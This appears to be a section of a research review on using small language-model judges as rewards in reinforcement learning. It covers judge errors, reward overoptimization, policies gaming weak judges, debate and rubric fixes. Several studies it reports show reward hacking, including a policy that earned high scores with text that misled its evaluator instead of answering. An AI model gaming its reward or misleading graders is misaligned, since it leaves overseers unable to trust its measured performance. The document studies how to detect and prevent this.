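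Evidence that judges lose track of long inputs is less clear. Lù and colleagues suggest that extra input distracts the judge, because GPT-4o mini's precision was lower when it saw a text version of the page as well as a screenshot (62.1%) than when it saw the screenshot alone (64.5%). But it also recognised more successes, so overall accuracy may not have changed. People can follow long runs reliably. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), where a run can have hundreds of steps, two reviewers agreed on whether subgoals were complete with a kappa of 0.94. Small judges may well do worse as runs get longer, but testing this properly would mean varying the length while keeping the task the same. Mohammadi's 8-billion-parameter judge failed on runs of about six steps, so length wasn't its main problem.

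### When the ground truth is wrong

Some apparent judge errors are errors in the label used to check the judge, but programs that inspect the final state are usually more reliable than judges. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language model judge agreed with them on 95. The judge was right on 92.2% of individual checklist items, but at that rate a judge gets three independent items all right only 78% of the time.

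Programs can be too strict, though. In a study by Lù and colleagues, the web benchmarks' official rules recognised only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. One rule accepted "Acadia National Park" as an answer but rejected a full sentence containing it. Training with such a rule would penalise correct work, and a judge that accepted the sentence would appear wrong when compared with the rule.

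They can also be too lenient. Shi and colleagues used coding models to write 603 checking programs, all of which gave full marks to the correct reference files. The researchers then changed the most important number in the files for 38 tasks. The score didn't change in 25 cases and fell by at most 10.7% in the other 13, because the wrong number was one of many items in a weighted average.

Human labels need checking too. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert reviewed 30 of the *AgentRewardBench* runs that looked most successful and found 8 false positives. In one, the agent was asked to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. One person's review of 30 runs is too little to estimate the benchmark's error rate, but it suggests that the judges' precision of below 70% partly reflects disagreement about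 what counts as success. Before concluding that a small judge is wrong, a developer should reread a sample of the runs where it disagrees with the label and corrupt a few correct results to see whether the check detects the errors.

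## What happens when a policy is trained against a weak judge

Testing a judge on a fixed set of responses before training shows which mistakes it makes, but not how much the policy will learn to exploit them.

Researchers first measured the consequences with scalar reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one reward model as the gold evaluator, in place of human annotators, and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimised policies against the smaller models. The reward from the smaller model kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

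$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})}.$$

Here d is how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants that change smoothly with the size of the reward model. Under this formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a reward model.

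### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

With a small judge, true quality may never rise. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the GSM8K school word problems. Eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters supplied the rewards, in 12 pairings of policy and judge with two to four runs each. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. The reward came from the judge's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", so unreadable verdicts were not an issue. Training used GRPO with eight responses per problem for 150 to 250 steps, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

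The ground truth was the known answer to each problem. Accuracy in the table is the share of 200 held-out problems that the policy got right with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. A judge accepts an answer if the score it gives passes a cut-off. Wang set the cut-off before training so that the judge accepted 80% of correct responses. The false-positive rates come from responses sampled before training and during steps 101 to 150.

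| Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC at start | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Acceptance, start → step 150 | False-positive rate, start → late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.16 → 0.47 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.27 → 0.86 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.28 → 0.76 |
| 0.5B | OLMo 2, 7B | 0.829 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.27 → 0.89 |
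| 0.5B | Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.45 → 0.91 |
| 0.5B | OLMo 2, 1B | 0.759 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.43 → 0.99 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.45 → 0.99 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.873 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.22 → 0.54 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.808 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.36 → 0.78 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.702 | 0.61 → 0.47 | not logged | 0.55 → 0.99 |
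| 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.697 | 0.61 → 0.44 | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.54 → 0.91 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.56 → 0.98 |

With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rose from 0.68 to 1.00 while its accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The run would have looked very successful from the reward alone. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance rose from 0.47 to 0.58 and accuracy stayed at 0.33. Average accuracy never rose more than 0.037 above its starting value in any pairing. That is about one standard error with 200 problems, so small gains remain possible.

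Before training, every judge accepted 80% of correct responses but only 16% to 56% of incorrect ones. If the judges' errors had depended only on whether a response was correct, Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that accuracy would have improved in all 12 pairings. Instead, it fell by 0.08 or more in eight of them, so the policies must have learned to exploit systematic errors in the judging.

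A poor training recipe could also keep accuracy flat, so Wang repeated the training with the known answers as the reward, in two runs per policy, and tested the results on 500 held-out problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096). The 0.5-billion-parameter policy's rose by 0.022 (−0.015 to 0.059), which is not a detectable gain, so we can't attribute its failure to improve to the 7-billion-parameter judge. But the judges did cause the large falls in accuracy, because with the true reward the smaller policy's accuracy after 150 steps was 0.32, about where it started.

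The accuracy of the responses sampled during training was misleading. It rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings, and for the smaller policy with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge it went from 0.23 to 0.47. In the four rising pairings that Wang checked, most of the rise came from random samples concentrating on answers that were already the policy's most likely. For example, after 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's sampled accuracy on held-out problems was up by 0.23, but its greedy accuracy was up by only 0.035, which is within the noise. Training with the true reward had the same early effect. This effect helps anyone who uses the policy with random sampling, but a developer could easily mistake it for an improvement in mathematical ability.

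The accepted wrong answers were mostly ordinary mistakes. In one problem, the larger policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored the solution 0.82 out of 1. An AI agent classified 220 accepted answers that the automatic check had marked wrong, and Wang read them too. Of these, 127 had a wrong plan, 54 had an arithmetic error, and 28 used a quantity the policy had misread. Arithmetic errors were about as common with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge (9 of 40) as with the 1.5-billion-parameter one (10 of 40).

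*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found the same divergence with a different algorithm. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote answers to GSM8K problems, judged them itself, and then trained on its own preferences. The rate at which it accepted its own answers on 1,319 test problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy against the known answers stayed at about 0.20. When exact matching replaced the judge, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the acceptance rate didn't inflate.

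The 0.20 is low because Zhou made the policy answer with little written reasoning, and this choice largely determines the size of the gap. With π as the share of correct answers, acceptance exceeds accuracy by

$$(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}-\pi\,(1-\mathrm{TPR})\;\le\;1-\pi .$$

If a policy is right 20% of the time, the gap between the judge's score and its true accuracy can reach 0.80, and the policy here reached 0.74. When the policy could write out its reasoning, it started at 84% accuracy on a related test set and the gap was 0.09. A weak judge is therefore most dangerous on tasks that the policy usually fails.

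### The judge's accuracy or its lead over the policy

One explanation of how fast and how far a policy exploits its judge is the judge's accuracy, since a judge that makes fewer mistakes leaves less to exploit. The other is the gap in ability between judge and policy. On this view, a capable policy finds mistakes that a weaker one would miss, so the same judge is easier for a stronger policy to exploit.

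Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, support the gap explanation. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge (Google doesn't publish the size of either). The judge could solve 67% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it. Its accuracy against the known answers peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept rising and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and actual correctness fell. This happened even though each reward was the average of eight verdicts.

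In a second experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. The policy exploited the weakened judge sooner. But this change both makes the judge less accurate and widens the gap, so the result fits both explanations.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put the gap into a formula borrowed from chess ratings. If the overseer has rating E_G and the model it oversees has rating E_H, the overseer wins with probability

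$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

Under the Elo formula, an overseer wins 50% of the time when its rating equals its opponent's, and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so raising both by the same amount doesn't change the overseer's chance of winning. Each rating is specific to a task and role, and rises with the model's general ability between a floor and a ceiling. Engels and colleagues fitted the formula to games between prompted models, such as one in which one model hides faults in code and the other tries to find them. No model in these games was trained against its overseer, so applying the formula to reward hacking is an extrapolation.

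The two explanations usually predict the same outcome, because a better judge is both more accurate and further ahead of the policy. To separate them, Wang compared pairings in which the more accurate judge had the smaller lead. He measured the lead as

$$\log\frac{\mathrm{AUC}}{1-\mathrm{AUC}}-\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where π is the policy's accuracy before training. His measure of exploitation, the fooled fraction, is the rise in the false-positive rate divided by the largest rise possible. If the rate goes from 0.27 to 0.86, the fooled fraction is 0.59/0.73 ≈ 0.81.

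| Comparison | Policy and judge | Judge's AUC | Judge's lead | Steps until half fooled | Late fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B with Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B with Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.873 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B with Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B with Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.808 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the policy exploited the judge with the larger lead sooner and more thoroughly, which suggests that the lead was not what determined how long a judge held up.

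The full set of 12 pairings supports the same conclusion, but not conclusively. The late fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with its lead (−0.80 to 0.34). The interval for the difference between these two correlations runs from −0.95 to exactly zero. For the speed of exploitation, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. More pairings of the same kind would be of limited help, because the lead is a function of the AUC minus a constant for each policy. For a given policy, ranking the judges by AUC or by lead gives the same order, so all the evidence that separates the explanations comes from the contrast between two policies.

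The 12 pairings also provide little evidence about judges clearly weaker than the policy, the case that interests Kenton and colleagues. Only the 0.6-billion-parameter judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved nearly as many problems (58.5% against 61%). The policy exploited it no sooner than it exploited the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which had a similar AUC. But the two judges come from different Qwen generations, and both ended up accepting almost every wrong answer.

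Gao and colleagues provide some older evidence against the gap explanation. Their larger policy overoptimised about as much as their smaller one against the same reward model, though they compared only two policy sizes.

Wang's study is a single-author preprint that covers one task and uses one judge prompt and very small policies. He states that Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction. He chose the two comparisons in advance, but only as descriptive contrasts, and added the accuracy analysis and the 12-pairing correlations after seeing results. The judge's accuracy currently looks like the better guide when the judge is at least as capable as the policy. When the policy is much more capable than the judge, nobody has yet separated the two explanations.

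### Judges that reason before scoring

Accuracy on fixed responses can also be a poor guide to training results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that give a score from 0 to 9 immediately with judges that reason first. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The gold evaluator, GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters, labeled about 164,000 responses for training the judges and later scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts. The study used no ground truth.

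Most of the reasoning judges were trained first to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold evaluator on 738 responses, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. They then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

| Judge | Agreement with gold evaluator | Did the gold evaluator's scores show reward hacking? |
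|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Yes |
| 14B, immediate score, with rubrics from the gold evaluator | 89.7 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | No |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Yes |

Every policy trained with a judge that scored immediately eventually got worse according to the gold evaluator, whatever the judge's size. Larger judges only delayed the decline and raised the peak. Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept improving, although the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold evaluator slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter immediate-score judge did. The gold score declined with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but less than with the immediate-score judge of the same size.

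Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it earned its high gold scores with text that misled the evaluator instead of answering the prompt. The policy also misled a different evaluator, GPT-4.1, which preferred its creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

The reasoning judges were trained on the gold evaluator's reasoning, so they probably shared some of its errors. The "No" entries in the table therefore mean that the gold evaluator failed to detect reward hacking, at least for the Llama policy. The declines under the other judges are more trustworthy, because in those cases the gold evaluator detected a problem that the training judge had missed.

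### Losses that the reward never measured

A policy can also lose abilities that the judge never assesses. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the company Gnani.AI, describes such a case in an experimental branch of a model for English and eight Indian languages. The judge was not small, with 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active for each token. It scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 87.3 for a judge with 235 billion parameters. Models had labeled its training data, and nobody had checked it against human preferences in Indian languages.

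Training against this judge improved results on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, by 13.2 points. But on translation into English, the share of outputs in the English script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the policy often copied the source text. On questions that ask for a short phrase from a passage, the policy answered in a sentence. This lowered its word overlap with the reference answers by 24 to 38 points, although the sentence usually contained the phrase.

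Longer answers may suit the open-ended conversations on which the judge compared responses, but the policy also gave them on tasks where they were inappropriate. Rewards computed by programs can cause similar problems. In a separate run with no such judge, the main rewards covered mathematics, tool use, structured output and multiple choice, and none depended on the language of the answer. The share of Indian-language questions that the policy answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

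Raj and colleagues repaired much of the damage from training against the judge without using a new reward. They trained the policy on its own responses to match the token probabilities of the model from before that training. This recovered 81% of the losses over six benchmarks and kept about three quarters of the gains in code and mathematics. Averaging the weights of the two models took less compute but recovered only 41% of the loss on short-phrase questions, while matching token probabilities recovered 84%.

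### Checking the truth and stopping in time

The most dependable safeguard is to measure true success on new responses throughout training. Zhou compares the final answers with known ones and keeps the result out of the reward and every prompt, so training doesn't reward the policy for influencing the check. On tasks without known answers, people have to label a sample of responses.

A developer can catch a serious problem with a small sample. Suppose they label 100 responses at each check and 80 of them are incorrect. If the judge's false-positive rate rises from 0.30 to 0.50 between two checks, the difference is about 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly clear. A rise to 0.40 would be only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance.

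The timing of checks matters as much as their sample size, and developers need to check a weaker judge earlier and more often. In Wang's runs, the smaller policy had half fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge by about step 19, so a first check at step 50 would have come too late. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the same policy took well over 100 steps to reach that point in most runs.

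Some warning signs are visible without labels. As the policy trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to exploit its judge, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A drop like this doesn't prove that anything is wrong, but it is easy to measure and is a reason to label some responses.

Early stopping means keeping the version of the policy from before true quality declines. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, stopping at the peak would have kept more than half of the improvement that the true reward gave. They point out that nobody can locate the peak without ground truth, because the training reward keeps rising past it. Early stopping also helps little when quality barely rises before it declines. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the best average accuracy of Wang's smaller policy was 0.015 above its starting point.

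### Penalties, mixed rewards and rubric dropout

The usual protection against reward hacking is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but the evidence that it works is weak. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the policy's reward from the imperfect reward model but did not measurably raise its gold score. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama policy against their 14-billion-parameter immediate-score judge at four penalty strengths between 0.001 and 0.1, and saw reward hacking at all four.

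These results make sense if the penalty mostly controls how far the policy moves and not in which direction. A strong penalty then works much like stopping early. In the earlier example of a judge that favours one style, true success was highest at an intermediate penalty. Finding the best penalty takes the same ground-truth measurements as finding the best time to stop.

A developer can also mix ground truth into the reward, as Egashira and colleagues did by using an error-free verifier on some steps. However, filtering can change the mixture. Raj and colleagues used 70% judge-scored prompts and 30% prompts with checkable answers, but their software discarded groups in which all rewards were equal. Such filters tend to keep an imperfect judge's groups, and this one removed 35% to 49% of the checkable groups and none of the judge's. That left roughly 80% judge-scored and 20% checkable groups,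 and the attempt failed.

Rubric dropout omits a random selection of criteria each time the judge scores a group, so that the policy can't rely on a fixed list. None of the experiments in this section tests it. It may not help much when the judge consistently misjudges a criterion. If each criterion appears in two thirds of the updates, misjudged and sound criteria both lose a third of their influence, so the policy learns more slowly from both and the balance between them stays much the same. Dropout may still help if a policy exploits particular combinations of criteria.

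### Changing the judge

Updating the judge addresses the problem more directly. The developer collects new responses from the current policy, has people or a gold evaluator label them, and trains the judge on the results. Liu and colleagues' judges weren't updated this way, because their training data came only from other models. Kenton and colleagues mention updating as an alternative to their method and doubt that it will keep working as policies improve, but they don't test it.

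A model can learn to grade a policy's responses if it has the true labels. In one experiment, a model of the same class as the policy became accurate after it was trained to classify fixed solutions as correct or incorrect. Such a judge may fail as the policy trains further. Wang cites work by Huang and colleagues in which policies still exploited more accurate mathematics verifiers, especially fine-tuned ones. The judge also has to be updated throughout the run.

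Adding more judges gives limited protection. Zhou accepted an answer only when three judges agreed. The judges came from different model families and had 4 to 12 billion parameters. After the policy had trained against one of them, the panel accepted 55% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 44%. The difference between the panel's true- and false-positive rates fell from 0.31 to 0.09.

A better fix in Zhou's experiments was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's. The false-positive rate on wrong answers dropped from 0.72 to 0.01, and it remained at zero during training when this judge supplied the reward. If the judge works independently and accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by reaching the same wrong answer. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer short enough to compare, so it doesn't work for essays.

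Kenton and colleagues propose debate instead. The policy also plays a critic that argues against each solution, and the judge reads both sides before deciding. The critic's reward is one minus the solver's. Accuracy peaked at 0.747, compared with 0.726 without the critic and 0.773 with the true reward, and then stayed near its peak. With the weakened judge, letting the solver reply to the critic improved results further.

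Some of this stability may reflect slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solving problems. The critic can also exploit the judge. In early experiments it soon won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues had to restrict what it could write. Two simpler changes, showing the judge two solutions at once and requiring numbered steps, gave worse results than the ordinary judge.

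## What better prompts and rubrics can fix

The easiest way to change a judge is to reword its prompt, which requires no training or larger model. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much this helps, changing one feature of the prompt at a time and training new policies with each version.

By default, the judge reads one criterion per call, writes a critique and then answers true or false. The alternatives were a rating from 0 to 10, a verdict before the critique, a verdict with no critique, and one call covering all the criteria. The policies had 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the judges had 3 and 20 billion. Each policy was trained with each judge on medical questions and on scientific ones. A 120-billion-parameter gold evaluator then scored the trained policies on two test sets per subject, and the study used no ground truth. That gives 16 comparisons for each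 alternative, eight per judge.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and the average changes below come from the mean scores in the paper.

| Change to the default prompt | 3B judge: comparisons won | 3B judge: average change | 20B judge: comparisons won | 20B judge: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 3 of 8 | +0.004 | 7 of 8 | +0.011 |
| Verdict, then critique | 8 of 8 | +0.018 | 4 of 8, 2 ties | under +0.001 |
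| Verdict only | 4 of 8, 1 tie | +0.008 | 4 of 8 | −0.002 |
| All criteria in one call | 3 of 8 | −0.012 | 3 of 8 | −0.004 |

Ratings beat true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence on its own, because a fair coin lands heads at least 10 times in 16 about 23% of the time. Putting the verdict before the critique scored best or tied for best among the three critique formats in 12 of 16 comparisons. Judging all the criteria in one call won in only 6 of 16.

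Giving the verdict first helped the 3-billion-parameter judge most clearly, as it trained better policies in all eight comparisons. The average gain was 0.018, compared with 0.011 from keeping the default prompt and switching to the 20-billion-parameter judge. Both gains are small, and more than half of the 0.018 comes from the smaller policy's results on science.

Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it. This is plausible, because a language model writes one token at a time, so a critique written after the verdict can't influence it. The verdict-first and verdict-only prompts should therefore produce nearly the same rewards, but with the 3-billion-parameter judge the average gain was 0.018 for verdict-first and 0.008 for verdict-only. The difference must come from minor differences in wording or chance, so a gain of about 0.01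 in this study doesn't mean much.

The pattern was less clear when the policy and judge each had 7 billion parameters. Giving the verdict first raised the score on three of four test sets by a total of 0.014 and lowered it on the fourth by 0.035. The result also doesn't mean that small judges shouldn't reason. The reasoning judges in the previous section did well, but Liu and colleagues had trained them on a stronger model's reasoning.

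### When accuracy and policy gains disagree

With the 20-billion-parameter judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts, but training with ratings usually produced better policies. This conflict may come partly from how the study measured accuracy. It compared true-or-false verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models, and ratings with those models' average rating. A judge that gives 7 when the average is 8 gets an accuracy of 0.9 for that criterion. The two accuracy figures are on different scales, so a drop from one to the other is hard to interpret.

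Comparing verdict-first and critique-first prompts is fairer, because the judge answers true or false in both. Giving the verdict first produced the highest accuracy of the three formats in five of eight settings. It also made the judges more lenient, raising the true-positive rate and lowering the true-negative rate. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, it increased ties for the smaller policy on medical questions from 36.3% to 43.7% of response pairs, but the policy still improved.

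So neither accuracy nor the tie rate reliably predicted which judge prompt would train the best policy. This isn't very surprising, because accuracy pools all prompts and counts every criterion equally, while GRPO compares responses to the same prompt and weights the criteria.

### Many criteria in one call

Judging the whole rubric at once takes fewer calls but made the 3-billion-parameter judge more lenient. It answered "true" more often at every position in the rubric, and the increase was larger for early and middle criteria than for those near the end. On science questions with the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, ties rose from 26.3% to 63.6% of response pairs. The 20-billion-parameter judge changed much less.

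Uneven leniency is worse than uniform leniency, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. If the judge accepts the early criteria for nearly every response, those criteria stop affecting the update. Many rubrics list the essential criteria first, so these may lose the most influence. Shuffling the order for each prompt would spread the effect across the criteria, though none of these studies tested that.

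Larger judges have a similar problem with long lists. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations with 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. The four judges with known sizes have 30 to 120 billion parameters. Each judge checked the rules both one per call and all together in a single call.

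Checking each rule alone and checking the full list at once gave significantly different violation rates for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge. The judge almost always reported fewer violations when it was given the full list. In an example from Liao and colleagues' summary on a Princeton blog, an assistant told a user that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violations when it was given the full list.

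A tendency to answer yes can't explain the results of both studies. Most criteria in the study by Zhang, Li and colleagues describe something good, so a lenient judge mostly outputs "true". The judge in the Princeton study is asked whether the response broke a rule, so being lenient there means outputting "no".

Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent on a conversation if its verdict on the full list of rules differs from the one implied by its separate verdicts. The inconsistency rate rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of this rise would happen even if the list didn't affect interpretation. Suppose each separate call wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time. With two rules, about 2% of harmless conversations get at least one false report, and with 57 rules about 44% do. But this accumulation of false reports can't explain why the violation rate for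 a single rule falls, because that comparison uses the same rule both times.

The study has no ground truth, so it doesn't show which verdict was right. Many of the largest changes were on style rules such as "Be warm", where a judge that sees only one rule might be too strict. But all six judges also became more lenient on a rule against pursuing objectives beyond those the model was given, and developers would want that one enforced strictly.

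Asking the judge to reason through every rule didn't reliably help. When the prompt required a verdict on each rule before the overall verdict, inconsistency fell for three judges and rose for two. Two other changes worked better:

- *Training.* Liao and colleagues rewarded a 31-billion-parameter Gemma judge for overall verdicts that matched its own separate ones. Inconsistency on new conversations fell from 0.709 to 0.375. The training changed 36.4% of the overall verdicts and only 3.7% of the verdicts on individual rules.
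- *Clearer rules.* A Gemma model of the same size looked for conversations on which the rules were ambiguous, and also revised the rules to remove the ambiguity. The two best revisions made 17.8% and 21.4% of new conversations consistent and 4.0% inconsistent. Both added explicit priorities between rules, and exemptions for some of them.

Both changes make the judge more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Liao and colleagues didn't train a policy with any of these judges. For a small judge, scoring one criterion per call is still safer when the budget allows it.

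### What written criteria add

A rubric can help more than a change of format because it can contain knowledge the judge lacks. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had larger models write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, usually giving the models a reference answer to work from.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, to avoid overcorrecting. A small judge may well not know this, but the rubric requires the response to recommend about 150, so the judge only has to look for that number.

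Rubrics also pass on mistakes. A chemistry question in the same collection asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The rubric gives 4 points out of a maximum of 5 for explaining how immulcifiers change solubility. A judge that applies this criterion correctly rewards the policy for going along with the error.

In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini judged the responses of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, training with a rubric-based judge raised the policy's score by up to 31% relative to training with a judge that had no rubric. GPT-4o-mini also scored HealthBench, so part of this gain may come from the policy learning to fit that model's scoring biases. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was smaller, at up to 7%, but more trustworthy because its multiple-choice science questions have checkable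 answers.

Gunjal and colleagues then repeated the medical training with different judges. They call the results "judge accuracy" in one sentence of the appendix but discuss them as the quality of the trained policies, which fits the range of the numbers better.

| Judge | Policy score with rubric | Policy score without rubric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% | 4.7 |
| Qwen, 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% | 0.1 |
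| Qwen, 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | 2.6 |

The smallest judge, with 7 billion parameters, gained the most, and with a rubric it trained a better policy than the 14- and 32-billion-parameter judges did. Chance probably explains part of that ordering, since there is no obvious reason why a 14-billion-parameter judge should gain almost nothing. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores. For trained policies, the claim that rubrics help small judges most therefore rests on a single result from the 7-billion-parameter judge.

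A second experiment, which involved no training, also supports the claim. The judges rated about 3,000 pairs of medical answers. Each pair had an answer approved by a practitioner and a version that a model had deliberately made worse. Rubrics helped judges of every size score the better answer higher, and smaller judges improved the most. The test favors these rubrics because their writers saw reference answers that probably resembled the approved ones. Rubrics that models wrote without a reference answer also helped, but less.

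The source of the knowledge matters more than the design of the rubric. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, a policy scored 23.9% after training with a judge that was given only the response, and 31.7% when the judge was also given a reference answer. The score was 32.4% with rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote without a reference and 35.9% with rubrics it wrote with one, slightly above the 34.8% for rubrics by human experts. Even rubrics that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote without a reference led to a score of 31.9%.

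Most of the design choices Gunjal and colleagues tested made little difference. Removing the criteria about common mistakes left the score at 37.2%, and removing the labels that mark criteria as essential or optional raised it to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", worked worse than a separate rubric for each question.

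Their best method has the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall rating from 1 to 10. Judging all criteria in one call gave poor results, but an overall rating needs no separate verdict on each criterion, and GPT-4o-mini is probably a stronger judge than the 3-billion-parameter model. Zhang, Li and colleagues had similar success when judges of 20 and 30 billion parameters read the whole rubric and picked the best of several responses. The chosen response scored 7.8 points out of 100 higher than a single response when picked from four, and 17.2 points higher when picked from 40. Nobody has shown that a judge of 3 billion parameters can do the same.

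### Rewriting the prompt automatically

A developer can also have a language model improve the judge's prompt. Most methods repeat the same few steps, which look like this when the prompt belongs to a judge:

1. People label a sample of responses, and the developer divides the labels into one set for finding errors, one for choosing between prompts, and one for the final test.
2. The judge scores a small batch from the first set, and a program compares its verdicts with the labels.
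3. A second model, often a stronger one, reads the prompt and the judge's mistakes and writes a diagnosis. It might write that the judge accepts a requirement as met when the response only mentions the topic.
4. The same model revises the prompt to correct the problem.
5. The judge scores the batch again. If agreement has improved, the new prompt goes on to the second set of labels.
6. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The prompt with the best score on the second set wins, and the third set shows how good it really is.

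An early version was ProTeGi, from *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023). It calls the written diagnosis a textual gradient, by analogy with the numerical gradient that shows how to change a model's weights to reduce its error. In each round, it writes many variants of the current prompts and keeps the best few (beam search). To reduce the number of model calls, it tests candidates on small batches and tests the promising ones more, as *GAAPO* (2025) explains. A survey, *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023), cites gains of up to 31% over the initial prompts. The tasks included detecting fake news and detecting attempts to get around a model's safety rules, which are similar to a judge's task.

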